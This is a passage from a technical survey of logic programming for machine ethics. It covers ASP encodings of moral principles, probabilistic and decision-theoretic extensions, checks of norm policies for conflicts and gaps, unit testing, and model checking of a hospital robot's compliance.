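In this version, the Good consists of being helpful, so a cure counts as 1, a death as −1 and an unchanged patient as 0. Berreby and colleagues then base the Good on the right to life. Any outcome that doesn't kill the patient now counts as good, even if it leaves them ill. The totals become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. The doctor's decision changes from the treatment with the most deaths to the one with the fewest, although the patients and the principle of the Right are the same.

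The framework also includes a rule based on Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as means. It forbids all three treatments because the code rejects any action that affects someone in a way that was not its aim, and the doctor aims only to cure. A treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would therefore be impermissible, although nobody has used that patient for anything. Berreby and colleagues describe their rules as one of many possible translations of the philosophy. This one looks like a poor translation, but a critic can identify the line that needs changing.

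### How much an encoding can settle

Anyone who runs one of these programs gets the same verdict from the same facts and can change one premise to see whether the verdict changes, but neither is a reason to accept the principle. In the *loop* case, the side track leads back to the five, and the train stops only because it hits a heavy man on the loop. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite surveys in which most people reject diverting the train, in line with the doctrine of double effect. In a later chapter, *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, they report that most philosophers find it permissible. The *doctrine of triple effect* supports the philosophers' view by distinguishing between acting *in order that* a harm occurs, which it forbids, and acting *because* the harm will occur, which it can allow. Logic programs can express both doctrines, but a solver can't determine which is right.

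A verdict can also depend on how the programmer divides up events. In Berreby and colleagues' trolley program, a single event, the crash, both kills the onlooker and stops the train. A programmer could instead split it into a collision, which stops the train, and a death that follows from the collision. The collision then prevents the deaths of the five without itself killing anyone. The onlooker's death is still harmful, but it prevents nothing. No event meets both conditions of the rule, so the push becomes permissible even though what happens on the track is the same. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

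Saptawijaya and Pereira reply to the first point that they aim to show that logic programming can express moral views and reproduce the conclusions people have drawn from them, not to defend those views or resolve the dilemmas. Deckert and colleagues also say that they are not proposing a moral theory, and hope that trying to implement one will expose ambiguities in human ethics. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) extends the usual argument for default negation to ethical rules, because these rules also have exceptions.

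A defender could answer the second point by blaming the doctrine, since the problem of closeness is older than any of these programs. That is a good defence of the programs as tools for studying ethics, but it is less help to someone building a robot, who has to choose one description of events before the robot can act. At the least, the designer could run the program with several reasonable descriptions and refer the decision to a person if the verdicts differ. Better causal models may also help, though somebody would still have to decide what the events are. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018), from the same group, develops a causal model that also uses counterfactuals.

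### Adding probabilities with P-log

The program in the medical example treats success rates as exact counts, as if 15 of every 100 patients on Alpha were sure to recover. Plain ASP cannot express probabilities, so the earlier choice rule for the lab door produces the same two starting states whether the chance of a locked door is 1% or 99%.

Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, add probabilities to ASP in a language called P-log. They interpret a probability as an agent's degree of belief. The designer declares which properties are random and can state how likely their values are:

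```
door : {open, shut, locked}.
random(door).
pr(door = open) = 1/2.
```

This program has three answer sets, which P-log treats as possible worlds. The door is open with probability 1/2. The designer has not given probabilities for the other two states, so P-log splits the remaining 1/2 equally, giving each 1/4. If there are several random properties, P-log multiplies the probabilities of a world's random values, then divides this product by the sum of the products for all worlds so that the probabilities add up to 1.

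Dividing each probability by their total can hide a mistake. If the designer gives all three states a probability of 1/2, each ends up with 1/3. Baral and colleagues call such programs *incoherent* and give conditions that guarantee coherence.

P-log also distinguishes observing something from making it happen. Suppose the lab door is locked one time in ten. A warning light comes on nine times in ten when the door is locked and one time in ten when it isn't. If the robot sees the light on, the statement `obs(light)` removes the worlds in which the light is off, and the probability of a locked door rises from 1/10 to 0.09/0.18, or 1/2. If a technician has switched the light on to test the bulb, the designer writes `do(light)` instead. P-log then stops treating the light as random, and the probability stays at 1/10.

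New information can also create possible worlds. For example, a designer can write that a door is open by default but that its state is random during a power cut. The probability that the door is open is 1 until someone adds the power cut as a fact, and then it falls to 1/3. Ordinary conditioning can't do this because it only removes worlds, so anything certain stays certain.

Baral and colleagues report that a P-log prototype diagnosed faults in the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, the same system USA-Advisor made plans for. The prototype was fairly efficient on programs with many logical rules but relatively few random properties.

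Saptawijaya and Pereira use probabilities for a different kind of moral judgement, in which a court has to decide whether someone acted intentionally. Their program estimates the probability of the action and the intention from the evidence. It then compares that probability with an agreed threshold for "beyond reasonable doubt", which is another premise that someone has to choose. New evidence can move the probability across the threshold and change the verdict.

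### Choosing by expected utility

P-log calculates probabilities but does not choose an action. *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues, 2024) adds decisions and *utilities*, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is. The aim is to find the decisions with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

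Suppose the hospital robot can take its sample through the ward or by the longer route through the hall. No ban is in force, but there is a 20% chance that the ward is crowded, in which case the robot gets stuck and the sample spoils.

```
0.2::crowded.
decision ward.
utility(early,10).  utility(later,6).  utility(stuck,-20).
early :- ward, not crowded.
stuck :- ward, crowded.
later :- not ward.
```

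The first line makes `crowded` true with probability 0.2. The second lets the robot choose the ward, and if it doesn't, it goes through the hall.

| Route | Ward clear (0.8) | Ward crowded (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 10 | −20 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Through the hall | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot should go through the hall. If the program used a choice rule for the crowd, weak constraints alone would not give this result, because the solver would pick the answer set in which the ward is clear, as with optimistic plans.

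Now suppose that a nurse sometimes clears a path through the crowd, but nobody knows how often. The designer can replace the rule for `stuck` with a disjunction:

```
stuck | early :- ward, crowded.
```

If the robot enters a crowded ward, there are now two answer sets, one with utility −20 and one with utility 10. Azzolini and colleagues use the *credal semantics*, which makes no assumption about how a world's probability is divided among its answer sets. Each strategy σ, or set of decisions, therefore has a lower and an upper expected utility:

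lower(σ) = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w) × (lowest utility of any answer set of w)

upper(σ) = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w) × (highest utility of any answer set of w)

The sums cover every world w that is possible under the strategy. For the ward, the lower value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the upper value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. For the hall, both values are still 6. The hall has the better lower value and the ward has the better upper value, so the method returns both strategies and someone else must choose between them.

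The interval can at least show what the designer needs to find out. If the nurse clears a path with probability *q*, the expected utility of the ward is 4 + 6*q*, which exceeds 6 when *q* is more than 1/3. Under P-log's assumption that unknown alternatives are equally likely, the ward would have an expected utility of 7 and be the better choice. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the nurse. The lower value of the interval is an average rather than the worst possible outcome, so a robot that chooses the ward may still get stuck and lose 20.

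Hard constraints need care in these programs because they can remove a bad outcome from the calculation without making it any less likely in the hospital. Suppose the designer of the original version adds `:- stuck.` to keep the robot from getting stuck. If the robot chooses the ward and the ward is crowded, that world now has no answer set. Azzolini and colleagues suggest ignoring such worlds when only some are inconsistent. The ward then beats the hall, scoring 8 from the remaining world, or 10 if that world's probability is rescaled to 1.

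The number of cases also grows exponentially. With *d* decisions and *n* probabilistic facts, listing them all requires at least 2<sup>*d*+*n*</sup> answer sets, and Azzolini and colleagues found that this approach failed beyond about 20 decisions and facts combined. They developed a faster method that compiles the program into a logical circuit. When choosing which customers should receive an advertisement, this method solved a case with 15 customers in about six minutes but ran out of memory at 16. In two other tests, it reached 18 decisions and 18 probabilistic facts. All the test programs were synthetic.

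In this framework, the robot must also choose a strategy before it learns which world it is in, so it can't plan to look into the ward first and go through the hall only if it sees a crowd. Decisions that depend on later observations need a model with several stages, such as those that probabilistic model checkers analyse.

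## Checking the rules for gaps and contradictions

The planners and decision methods described so far take the norms as given. If two norms contradict each other, or no norm covers a case, the solver may return a plan anyway, and the plan won't reveal the fault. Designers therefore need to check the norms before checking agents' behaviour against them.

### Consistent and categorical norm policies

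Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, introduced AOPL and two properties to check. A norm policy is *consistent* if its ASP translation has at least one answer set in every state of the agent's world, and *categorical* if the translation has exactly one in every state.

Take the ward's two defeasible norms, `ban` for the rounds and `rush` for urgent samples, without the preference between them. Their conditions give four states:

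| Conditions that hold | Answer sets | Entering the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | Unregulated |
| `rounds` | 1 | Forbidden |
| `urgent` | 1 | Permitted |
| Both | 2 | Permitted in one, forbidden in the other |

This norm policy is consistent, but the last row keeps it from being categorical. Adding `prefer(rush,ban)` makes it categorical by removing the answer set that forbids entry. The first row does not change, so a categorical norm policy can still leave actions unregulated.

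Preferences can also create gaps. Suppose one author adds `prefer(rush,ban)` and another, without seeing that line, adds `prefer(ban,rush)`. When an urgent sample arrives during rounds, each preference disables one norm, so the only answer set contains no verdict on entering the ward. The norm policy still counts as categorical, even though its authors disagree.

### Some answer sets or all of them

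When there are two answer sets, an auditor who wants to rely on a permission should check that the norms permit the action in *every* answer set (cautious reasoning). An auditor looking for possible violations should check whether the norms forbid the action in *at least one* (brave reasoning). For an urgent sample during rounds, the first check fails and the second finds a possible violation. Either result is a reason to stop and clarify the norms.

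Gelfond and Lobo call a single action *weakly compliant* if the norms do not entail that it is forbidden. Entering the ward with an urgent sample during rounds meets this definition, because only one of the two answer sets forbids it. Unregulated and explicitly permitted actions also meet it, so an auditor who checks only for weak compliance can't tell the three cases apart.

The ambiguity matters even more in a planner. A constraint can discard plans that break norms, but the solver selects the answer set along with the actions, so it can select the one in which entry is permitted. This flaw, which optimistic plans share, lets the robot drive into the ward during rounds under a plan that contains no violation.

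### When a duty meets a ban

Suppose the hospital adds a strict norm that the robot must go to the ward when a patient's alarm sounds, because it carries a defibrillator:

```
obl(go(ward)) if alarm
```

If the alarm sounds during rounds and the sample isn't urgent, the program derives both `obl(go(ward))` and `-permitted(go(ward))`, so the robot breaks a norm whether it enters the ward or stays out. The norm policy still passes the consistency and categoricity tests because AOPL treats the two atoms as unrelated.

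Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, adds rules that look for such clashes and ranks them by urgency:

| Urgency | Clash | Example in the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | The agent must do something forbidden | The alarm sounds during rounds |
| 2 | The agent must refrain from something permitted | The sample is urgent, but a nurse has ordered the robot to keep out |
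| 3 | The agent must do something that the norms neither permit nor forbid | The alarm sounds outside rounds, with no urgent sample |

The framework also covers conflicting duties. If the norms require the robot both to enter and not to enter, it can't comply, but ASP again finds no contradiction.

Meyer and Inclezan's earlier architecture, APIA, treated clashes between duties and permissions as inconsistencies in the norm policy. Inclezan's framework instead reports them to the norms' author, who decides what to change. In Inclezan and colleagues' work on behaviour modes, the planner also counts the steps in a plan where such a clash occurs. The paranoid mode rejects any plan that contains a clash, while the cautious mode accepts such plans.

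A repair can uncover another conflict. The hospital could add a defeasible norm that permits entry during an alarm and prefer it to `ban`. This settles the first and third rows of the table. But if the ward is under quarantine, the strict ban on entering still overrides the new permission, and the duty to answer the alarm again conflicts with a prohibition. The author therefore has to rerun the checks after each change.

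### Finding the statements responsible

Suppose the hospital had written both ward norms as strict. An urgent sample during rounds would then leave no answer set, so the author would learn that something was wrong but not which norms were to blame. Inclezan avoids this by turning each norm into data. Facts record its label, its conclusion, its conditions and the English sentence it came from:

```
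type(s1,strict).
head(s1,neg(permitted(go(ward)))).
mbr(b(s1),rounds).
text(s1,"Robots must not enter the ward during rounds.").
```

A fixed set of rules then works out which norms apply. "Permitted" and "not permitted" are now ordinary terms inside a predicate called `holds`, so an answer set can contain both without contradiction. This lets another rule, slightly shortened here, find the pair that clashes:

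```
inconsistency(E,R1,R2) :- holds(R1), head(R1,permitted(E)),
                          holds(R2), head(R2,neg(permitted(E))).
```

The framework explains three kinds of fault for a given action and state:

| Fault | What the author learns |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | The two English sentences that conflict, and the facts that made each of them apply |
| Underspecification | Either that no norm mentions the action, or which unmet conditions keep each relevant norm from applying |
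| Ambiguity | The two defeasible norms that support opposite verdicts, with no preference between them |

The explanation of ambiguity relies on a restriction that norms' conditions can refer to the state but not to other permissions or obligations. The state therefore determines which conditions hold and which strict norms apply. Inclezan argues that two answer sets can then contain opposite verdicts only if the conditions of two opposing defeasible norms both hold and there is no preference between them.

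A policy may be underspecified on purpose, but the gaps can still lead to worse plans. A planner that prefers explicitly permitted actions may never select a useful action that the policy's author forgot to permit. A general default would close the gaps, but in AOPL the author has to add a preference between the default and every defeasible norm it conflicts with. Craven proposed a cleaner arrangement, in which designers group norms into sets and specify that one set applies only when no rule in the others does.

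Inclezan's main example has four sentences about military missions:

1. An officer is not allowed to command a mission they authorised.
2. A colonel is allowed to command a mission they authorised.
3. A military observer can never authorise a mission.
4. An officer must command a mission if a superior orders it.

A literal translation makes sentences 1 and 2 both strict, so they contradict each other when a colonel has authorised a mission. Gelfond and Lobo, who devised the first three sentences, resolved this by making the first two defeasible and preferring the second. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to an engineer, who may know less about the subject than the norms' author. Resolving conflicts by hand would also be hard for a large norm policy. The framework instead reports the conflict to the norms' author. It also finds that sentence 4 conflicts with sentence 1 when a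 superior orders an officer to command a mission that the officer authorised.

The paper reports no timings or experiments, and a usable tool remains future work. Some rules would need corrections before a solver could run them. For example, the rule for the third level of urgency has a variable that occurs only in its head, which grounders reject. The framework is a well-defined method, but there is no evidence yet of how it performs on a large norm policy.

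Its definitions also consider one state at a time. The ward norms with the alarm have only 8 states, but a norm policy with 20 independent conditions has more than a million. A designer can have the solver choose the state:

```
{ holds(rounds) ; holds(urgent) ; holds(alarm) }.
found :- inconsistency(E,R1,R2).
:- not found.
```

Each answer set is now a state with a contradiction, and if there are no answer sets, the norms are free of contradictions in all 8 states. This search needs Inclezan's translation because under AOPL's original one, a contradictory state has no answer set, so the search would skip the states the designer wants to find. The designer should also include the static laws of the world, or the solver will report conflicts in states that can't occur.

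### Rules that are clear and wrong

A norm can be consistent with all the others and still not be what its author meant. The military example contains a good illustration. Sentence 2 lets colonels command missions they authorised, but the formal version is

```
permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if colonel(C)
```

This permits a colonel to command *any* mission. The checks cannot detect the difference because they compare norms with one another, not with their English text. Showing the original sentence next to the formal norm might help a careful reader, but the framework does this only after it has found a fault.

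### When missing information counts as false

Another error comes from the link between the norms and the robot's sensors. Suppose the robot may enter the hall only if there are no pedestrians in it:

```
permitted(go(hall)) :- not pedestrian.
-permitted(go(hall)) :- pedestrian.
```

These rules have exactly one answer set whether or not someone is in the hall, and they leave no gaps. But the atom `pedestrian` becomes true only if the camera reports someone. If the camera fails, `not pedestrian` holds, and the robot has permission to drive into the hall even if someone is there.

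Inclezan's checks can't find this problem because they cover only complete states, in which every fluent is either true or false. They leave out states in which nobody knows whether the hall is empty. Inclezan lists incomplete information as a subject for future work.

The repair is to require evidence that the hall is empty, using strong negation, and to forbid entry by default:

```
permitted(go(hall)) :- -pedestrian.
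-permitted(go(hall)) :- not -pedestrian.
-pedestrian :- scan(hall,empty), camera_ok.
```

| Camera | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a person | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Works and reports an empty hall | Permitted | Permitted |
| Reports nothing | Permitted | Forbidden |

The atom `camera_ok` should come from a successful self-test. If the designer writes `not camera_fault` instead, the original mistake returns, because an undetected fault counts as no fault. Even the repaired version can't protect against a camera that passes its self-test but still overlooks a person.

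Searching the program for `not` won't find every error of this kind. The ward ban contains no default negation, but it applies only if `rounds` is true, so it disappears if the timetable feed goes down. By contrast, a missing report of urgency is harmless during rounds because it leaves the ban in force. A designer can remove each input in turn and check whether any prohibition disappears.

The robot now stops whenever information is missing, even if it could safely continue. Suppose the camera gives no reading on 50 of every 1,000 trips, and the hall is empty on 45 of those. The repaired rules prevent five entries into an occupied hall but cause 45 unnecessary stops. Unnecessary stops become more frequent as the number of things the robot has to confirm grows. If an action requires ten independent confirmations, each available 95% of the time, the robot can act on only about 60% of the occasions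 when the action is safe (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.6).

Stopping may also be dangerous, for instance if the robot blocks a corridor during an emergency. It therefore makes sense to require proof of safety where a mistake could injure someone and to use ordinary defaults elsewhere. The robot can often avoid the choice by looking again or asking a person.

If a technician finds that the camera's report of a pedestrian was faulty, replacing it with `-pedestrian` would record the hall as empty, which nobody has established. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses the example of a faulty sensor to argue that updates should also be able to make an atom stop being true without making it false. The robot would then treat the hall as unknown and stay out.

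### Unit tests

Both kinds of error show up if someone states in advance what the norms should imply in a particular case and compares the program's answer. Programmers call such a check a *unit test*. Amendola, Berei and colleagues (2024), in *Unit Testing in ASP Revisited*, developed a language for writing unit tests in the comments of an ASP program, where solvers ignore them. A test for the ward might look like this:

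```
%** @test(name = "urgent_during_rounds",
      scope = { "ward_norms" },
      input = "rounds. urgent.",
      assert = {
        @trueInAll(atoms = "permitted(go(ward))."),
        @trueInAtLeast(number = 1,
                       atoms = "permitted(go(ward)).") }) **%
```

The scope names the rules to test, and the input supplies the facts. The first assertion requires entry to be permitted in every answer set, and the second requires at least one answer set in which it is permitted. Three versions of the ward norms show why the test needs both:

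| Version of the norms | Answer sets | First assertion | Second assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible, with the preference | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Defeasible, without the preference | 2 | Fails | Passes |
| Both strict | 0 | Passes | Fails |

In the last row, the first assertion passes because there is no answer set to violate it.

The tool turns each assertion into a small ASP program. To test whether an atom is true in every answer set, it adds a constraint that discards the answer sets containing that atom, and the test passes if none remain. For a list of several atoms, the published translation adds a separate constraint for each, which wrongly discards answer sets that contain some of the atoms but not all. Any such answer set should make the test fail. The tool itself may not have this error, but writing a separate assertion for each atom is safer.

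One of Amendola and colleagues' examples is a program that should find a round trip through every point of a network. In a test on four points, the program allows a route that visits them all but never returns to the start. Its constraints look reasonable, so few people would notice the missing requirement by reading the code.

To evaluate their tests, Amendola and colleagues took correct programs for three standard problems and made nine faulty versions of each, for example by deleting a rule or renaming a predicate. Every faulty version failed at least one test. The 5,700 test runs took 135 seconds in total. An older method, which often lists all the answer sets, completed only 4,373 of the runs in 10 hours.

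The tests ran quickly because the inputs were small. In the worst case, testing whether an atom is true in every answer set is coNP-complete for programs without disjunction, and checking assertions about the number of answer sets is harder still. Test designers rely on the *small-scope hypothesis*, which holds that many errors appear with only a few objects. Earlier experiments supported it for ASP programs. It is plausible for norms too, since two norms about the ward that conflict in a hospital with 200 rooms will usually also conflict in one with only a few. But the faults in this evaluation were artificial changes to textbook problems, so the results do not show how well unit tests detect misunderstandings of what a norm should mean.

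A useful test for the military norms would give the program a colonel and a mission that someone else authorised, and check that it derives no permission. A test for the hall would leave out the camera reading and check that the program derives a prohibition. Both tests would fail on the faulty versions, but somebody has to think of such cases first. Nurses and doctors could supply many of them without learning ASP. *Annotating Answer-Set Programs in LANA* (2012), which presents an earlier test language, recommends writing each test before the code and checking that it fails at first. If a test for a new norm passes before the norm is added, it is probably not testing that norm.

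A hospital could also use faulty versions of its rules to judge its tests. If it deletes the quarantine norm and every test still passes, no test covers quarantine.

Amendola and colleagues suggest that developers could use such tests to certify that a program meets ethical requirements. "Certify" is too strong for a finite list of examples, because each passed test shows only that the program gives the expected verdict for one input. A claim about all inputs needs an exhaustive search or a proof.

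## Checking that behaviour satisfies a property

A robot can break norms even when they are complete and free of contradictions. To check its behaviour, a designer searches for a counterexample, a trajectory where the required property fails. The ASP program encodes the robot's world, the rules by which the robot acts, and the negation of the property, so any answer set represents a violating trajectory.

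### Finding a violation and repairing the rule

Suppose that the doctors' rounds are in progress, that the hospital robot must not enter the ward, and that its action policy always takes the shortest route to the lab. The designer keeps the earlier description of the five rooms, writes `h` for the horizon, and removes the planner's choice rule and goal. These lines take their place:

```
#const h = 5.
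rounds.

% Action policy
occ(go(ward),T)  :- holds(in(robot,depot),T), T < h.
occ(go(lab),T)   :- holds(in(robot,ward),T),  T < h.
occ(go(store),T) :- holds(in(robot,hall),T),  T < h.
occ(go(lab),T)   :- holds(in(robot,store),T), T < h.
occ(wait,T)      :- holds(in(robot,lab),T),   T < h.

% Negated property
bad(T) :- occ(go(ward),T), rounds.
found  :- bad(T).
:- not found.
```

The solver returns one answer set. It contains `bad(0)`, so the robot breaks the ban with its first move, from the depot into the ward. The repair is to send the robot the other way round the ring:

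```
occ(go(hall),T) :- holds(in(robot,depot),T), T < h.
```

When this line replaces the first one, the program has no answer set. The robot now goes through the hall and the store and waits in the lab.

A careful designer will also delete `:- not found.` and run the program again. It should have an answer set, which shows that the robot's behaviour is possible. If the designer had mistyped the repair as `go(store)` instead of `go(hall)`, the precondition for moving would discard the only trajectory, because no door leads from the depot to the store. The check would still find no violation, but only because there was no behaviour left to examine. Leaving the planner's goal in the program is a similar mistake, because it hides any violation on a run that never reaches the lab.

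### What "no answer set" proves

Finding no answer set proves that no trajectory of up to `h` steps violates the property, given the starting states and actions in the program. For this robot, a horizon of five also covers all later behaviour. The action policy depends only on the current room, and there are five rooms. A trajectory of five moves has six positions, counting the start, so the robot has been in at least one room twice. Once a room repeats, the robot only repeats actions it has already taken.

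The proof so far covers only a robot that starts in the depot. A choice rule for the starting room extends it to all five:

```
1 { holds(in(robot,R),0) : room(R) } 1.
```

If the rounds can begin or end at any moment, a state consists of a room and the status of the rounds, which makes ten states. The robot's next state is no longer certain, but the shortest path to a violation never visits the same state twice, so a horizon of ten is enough. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of fluents. With 20 independent yes-or-no fluents there are more than a million states, and a program that needs a copy of its rules for every step cannot handle a horizon that long.

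### When the environment can choose

So far only the robot has moved. Suppose a patient is also walking through the same rooms, and the robot must never share a room with the patient. The robot starts in the depot and the patient starts in the store. At each step, each of them stays or moves to a neighbouring room.

After one step the robot can be in the depot, the ward or the hall, and the patient can be in the store, the lab or the hall. A program with choice rules for both generates nine combinations. A constraint against sharing a room removes one and leaves eight, including two in which the robot enters the hall and the patient goes elsewhere. The solver may well return one of these two, although entering the hall isn't safe because the patient could also go there. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against this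 use of constraints. It shows that the agent *can* comply, but the designer wants to know that nothing can make it violate the norm.

If the robot's move is fixed, an ordinary counterexample search shows whether the move is safe. The designer adds the move as a fact, lets the solver choose the patient's move, and asks for a solution that puts both in the same room. The planner dlv<sup>K</sup> tests its plans in this way. Finding a safe move and proving it safe within one program is harder, because the solver must find a robot move that works for *every* move by the patient.

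| Question | What the solver chooses | Complexity for a bounded horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot comply if the patient cooperates? | Both sets of moves | NP |
| Can the patient make this fixed plan fail? | The patient's moves | NP |
| Is there a plan that the patient can't make fail? | The robot's moves, checked against all the patient's | Σ₂ᵖ |

Adam and Eiter use a technique called *saturation* for the last kind of question. For the hospital it looks like this:

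```
go(depot) | go(ward) | go(hall).
pat(store) | pat(lab) | pat(hall).
safe :- go(R), pat(S), R != S.
pat(store) :- safe.  pat(lab) :- safe.  pat(hall) :- safe.
:- not safe.
```

The fourth line looks odd because it puts the patient in all three rooms at once whenever `safe` holds. It exploits the rule that an answer set must be a *minimal* set satisfying its reduct.

The first case is the ward. `safe` follows wherever the patient goes, and the fourth line then adds the patient's other moves. The full set, with `go(ward)`, `safe` and all three positions, is therefore the smallest set that satisfies the rules, and it is an answer set.

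If the robot enters the hall, `safe` doesn't follow from the smaller set {`go(hall)`, `pat(hall)`}. This set satisfies the reduct of the full set, because that reduct does not contain the constraint. The full set is not minimal, so it is not an answer set. The smaller set isn't one either, because the constraint rules out any set without `safe`. The program has two answer sets, one for waiting in the depot and one for entering the ward.

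Saturation is easy to get wrong. If the hall is locked to patients, a hard constraint against `pat(hall)` would discard the full set, which contains every position, and so reject every plan. Adam and Eiter instead derive the saturating atom from impossible moves, as in `safe :- pat(hall), locked(hall).` Ordinary weak constraints also fail, because the full set doesn't describe any one run, so the solver can't count a run's violations from it.

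An extension called ASP(Q) lets the designer write the quantifiers directly. One program describes the robot's moves and another describes the patient's, and the solver looks for an answer set of the robot's program such that the constraint holds for *every* answer set of the patient's program. This encoding is much easier to read. Adam and Eiter mention ASP(Q) as an alternative they have not yet tried.

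The extra difficulty increases their run times. In one of their test games, an agent crosses a 100-by-100 grid without stepping on plants or, in some versions, frogs that move unpredictably. Planning one step ahead took 0.27 seconds on average with plants only and 0.42 seconds with frogs. Planning six steps ahead took 0.41 seconds with plants only, but 6.5 seconds with frogs, after a start-up time of 55 seconds.

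### Agents that decide as they go

In the patient example, no fixed plan is safe for two steps, because by then the patient could be in any of the five rooms. A robot that looks before each move can stay safe forever, because the patient's next position is always one of three adjoining rooms and the robot can always reach a room outside those three. A designer who checks only fixed plans, and not action policies that react to what the robot sees, could wrongly conclude that the task is impossible.

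Saribatur and Eiter (2016), in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, developed a formal model for checking reactive policies. Their agent picks a target based on what it currently knows, gets a plan for reaching it from a planner, carries out the plan, observes the result and picks a new target. In their example, a robot searches for a missing person on a three-by-three grid. The robot can see only along its own row and column, and its policy is to keep moving to the farthest reachable point in view until it sees the person.

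The policy can fail. Three arrangements of obstacles look identical to the robot from the top left corner, and in each it goes to the far end of the first column. In the first arrangement, it finds the person there. In the second, it sees nothing new, and the farthest visible point is now the corner where it started, so it goes back and forth indefinitely. In the third, two points are equally far away, and whether the robot finds the person depends on which one it picks.

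Saribatur and Eiter keep the number of states manageable by grouping all states that the agent can't tell apart and treating the whole journey to a target as a single transition. Under their assumptions about the complexity of computing the individual steps, checking a policy is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

These simplifications work for checking whether the robot ever finds the person, but they could be dangerous for checking the ward ban. If the robot's target is the lab and its planner sends it through the ward, a transition that records only the start and the target omits the violation. To check norms about the robot's route, a designer would have to keep the intermediate states.

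### Runs that never end

A finite trajectory is enough to show that the ban on entering the ward was broken, since one step inside breaks it. A counterexample to "the robot eventually finds the person" has to be an infinite run, because however long the search robot has been looking, it might find the person at the next step.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), a common notation for properties of such runs, extends ordinary logic with operators such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The ward ban is written □¬enter, and □(request → ◇delivered) means that the robot must eventually meet every request.

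*Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models* (Heljanko and Niemelä, 2003) showed how an ASP solver can find infinite counterexamples with a finite program. If the last state of a trajectory is the same as an earlier one, the system can repeat the part in between forever. The program therefore guesses which earlier state matches the last one and checks the guess.

Suppose a colleague changes the repaired action policy so that the robot returns from the hall to the depot. The robot then never enters the ward, so the earlier check still passes. These lines search for an endless run that never reaches the lab:

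```
1 { loop(I) : I = 0..h-1 } 1.
:- loop(I), holds(F,I), not holds(F,h).
:- loop(I), holds(F,h), not holds(F,I).
:- holds(in(robot,lab),T).
```

At a horizon of two, the solver finds the run depot, hall, depot, with `loop(0)`. The robot moves back and forth between the two rooms forever, and the sample never arrives.

Heljanko and Niemelä translate any LTL formula that doesn't use the "at the next step" operator into rules in this style. The program grows only in proportion to the size of the system, the formula and the horizon. They model systems as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places, and let independent events happen at the same step, which can make counterexamples much shorter. In one benchmark with 531,440 reachable states, the solver found a deadlock almost instantly, at a horizon of one. When events had to happen one at a time, it took almost 12 minutes just to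 rule out deadlocks within nine steps.

Because the method searches only up to a fixed number of steps, Heljanko and Niemelä call a search that finds nothing "usually not conclusive" and recommend the technique more for finding bugs than for proving correctness. Bounded search does badly when the state space is small but the paths are long. In another of their benchmarks, the ASP search ran for 35 minutes without finding the deadlock, because reaching it took more than 29 steps. A conventional model checker that computes the set of reachable states found it in a tenth of a second, because there were only 536 such states.

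### Temporal operators inside ASP

Writing a time argument in every atom is tedious, and Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues argue in *Linear-Time Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) that it also limits what designers can express and prove. Ordinary ASP has no concise way to state a condition such as "never do A if B has held since C", and it cannot be used to prove that a planning problem has no solution of any length. *Temporal equilibrium logic* combines the operators of LTL with the definition of answer sets, so that rules can contain "always" and "eventually" and still use default negation.

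Temporal answer set programming has versions for infinite and finite runs. *Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* (2018) recommends the infinite version, computed with automata, for checking systems that run indefinitely. The finite version is better suited to planning and diagnosis. The solver telingo, an extension of clingo, implements it by lengthening the run step by step.

On a finite run, "eventually" means before the run ends. *Meta-Programming for Linear-time Temporal Answer Set Programming* (Hahn, Nemes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light that is red unless it is green. If a pedestrian pushes the button, the light must turn green at some later step. When the push comes at the second step, the program has no answer set for runs of one or two steps and exactly one for runs of three, in which the light is green at the end. The two-step run is impossible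 only because it ends before the light can change. Similarly, a check on a finite log would count a delivery as failed if the log ended while the robot was still on its way.

Telingo is fast but hard to modify, so Hahn and colleagues built metasp, in which ASP rules define each temporal operator. This makes it easier to add operators, such as "within five minutes". Finite runs and new operators don't directly help with an unpredictable environment, though. Adam and Eiter report that telingo can't run their saturation programs, because these have to derive facts about earlier steps from facts about later ones.

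### Obligations that stay open

Temporal ASP is also a natural way to check duties that an agent can fulfil later. In *Verifying Compliance of Business Processes with Temporal Answer Sets*, D'Aprile, Giordano and colleagues check an investment firm's procedures against its regulations. One norm obliges the firm to send a client a copy of the contract once the client signs an order. In their program, signing creates a *commitment*, which lasts until the firm sends the copy. The process complies if no execution leaves a commitment unfulfilled. They search for executions that violate this condition by extending Heljanko and Niemelä's method.

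The firm's process ends, but the logic describes infinite runs, so the program adds a dummy action that repeats forever after the last real one. An unfulfilled commitment is then one that stays open forever.

A check like this can also expose a missing exception. Under the example program's laws, the firm can send the contract only if it has confirmed the order, and a withdrawn order counts as unconfirmed. If a client could sign an order and then withdraw it, the firm would be obliged to send a copy that it never could. D'Aprile and colleagues use default negation for exceptions to norms, and an exception for withdrawn orders would remove the problem. Three of them, Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré, published a temporal deontic logic for the same kind of check in 2013.

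### Errors in the requirements for an infusion pump

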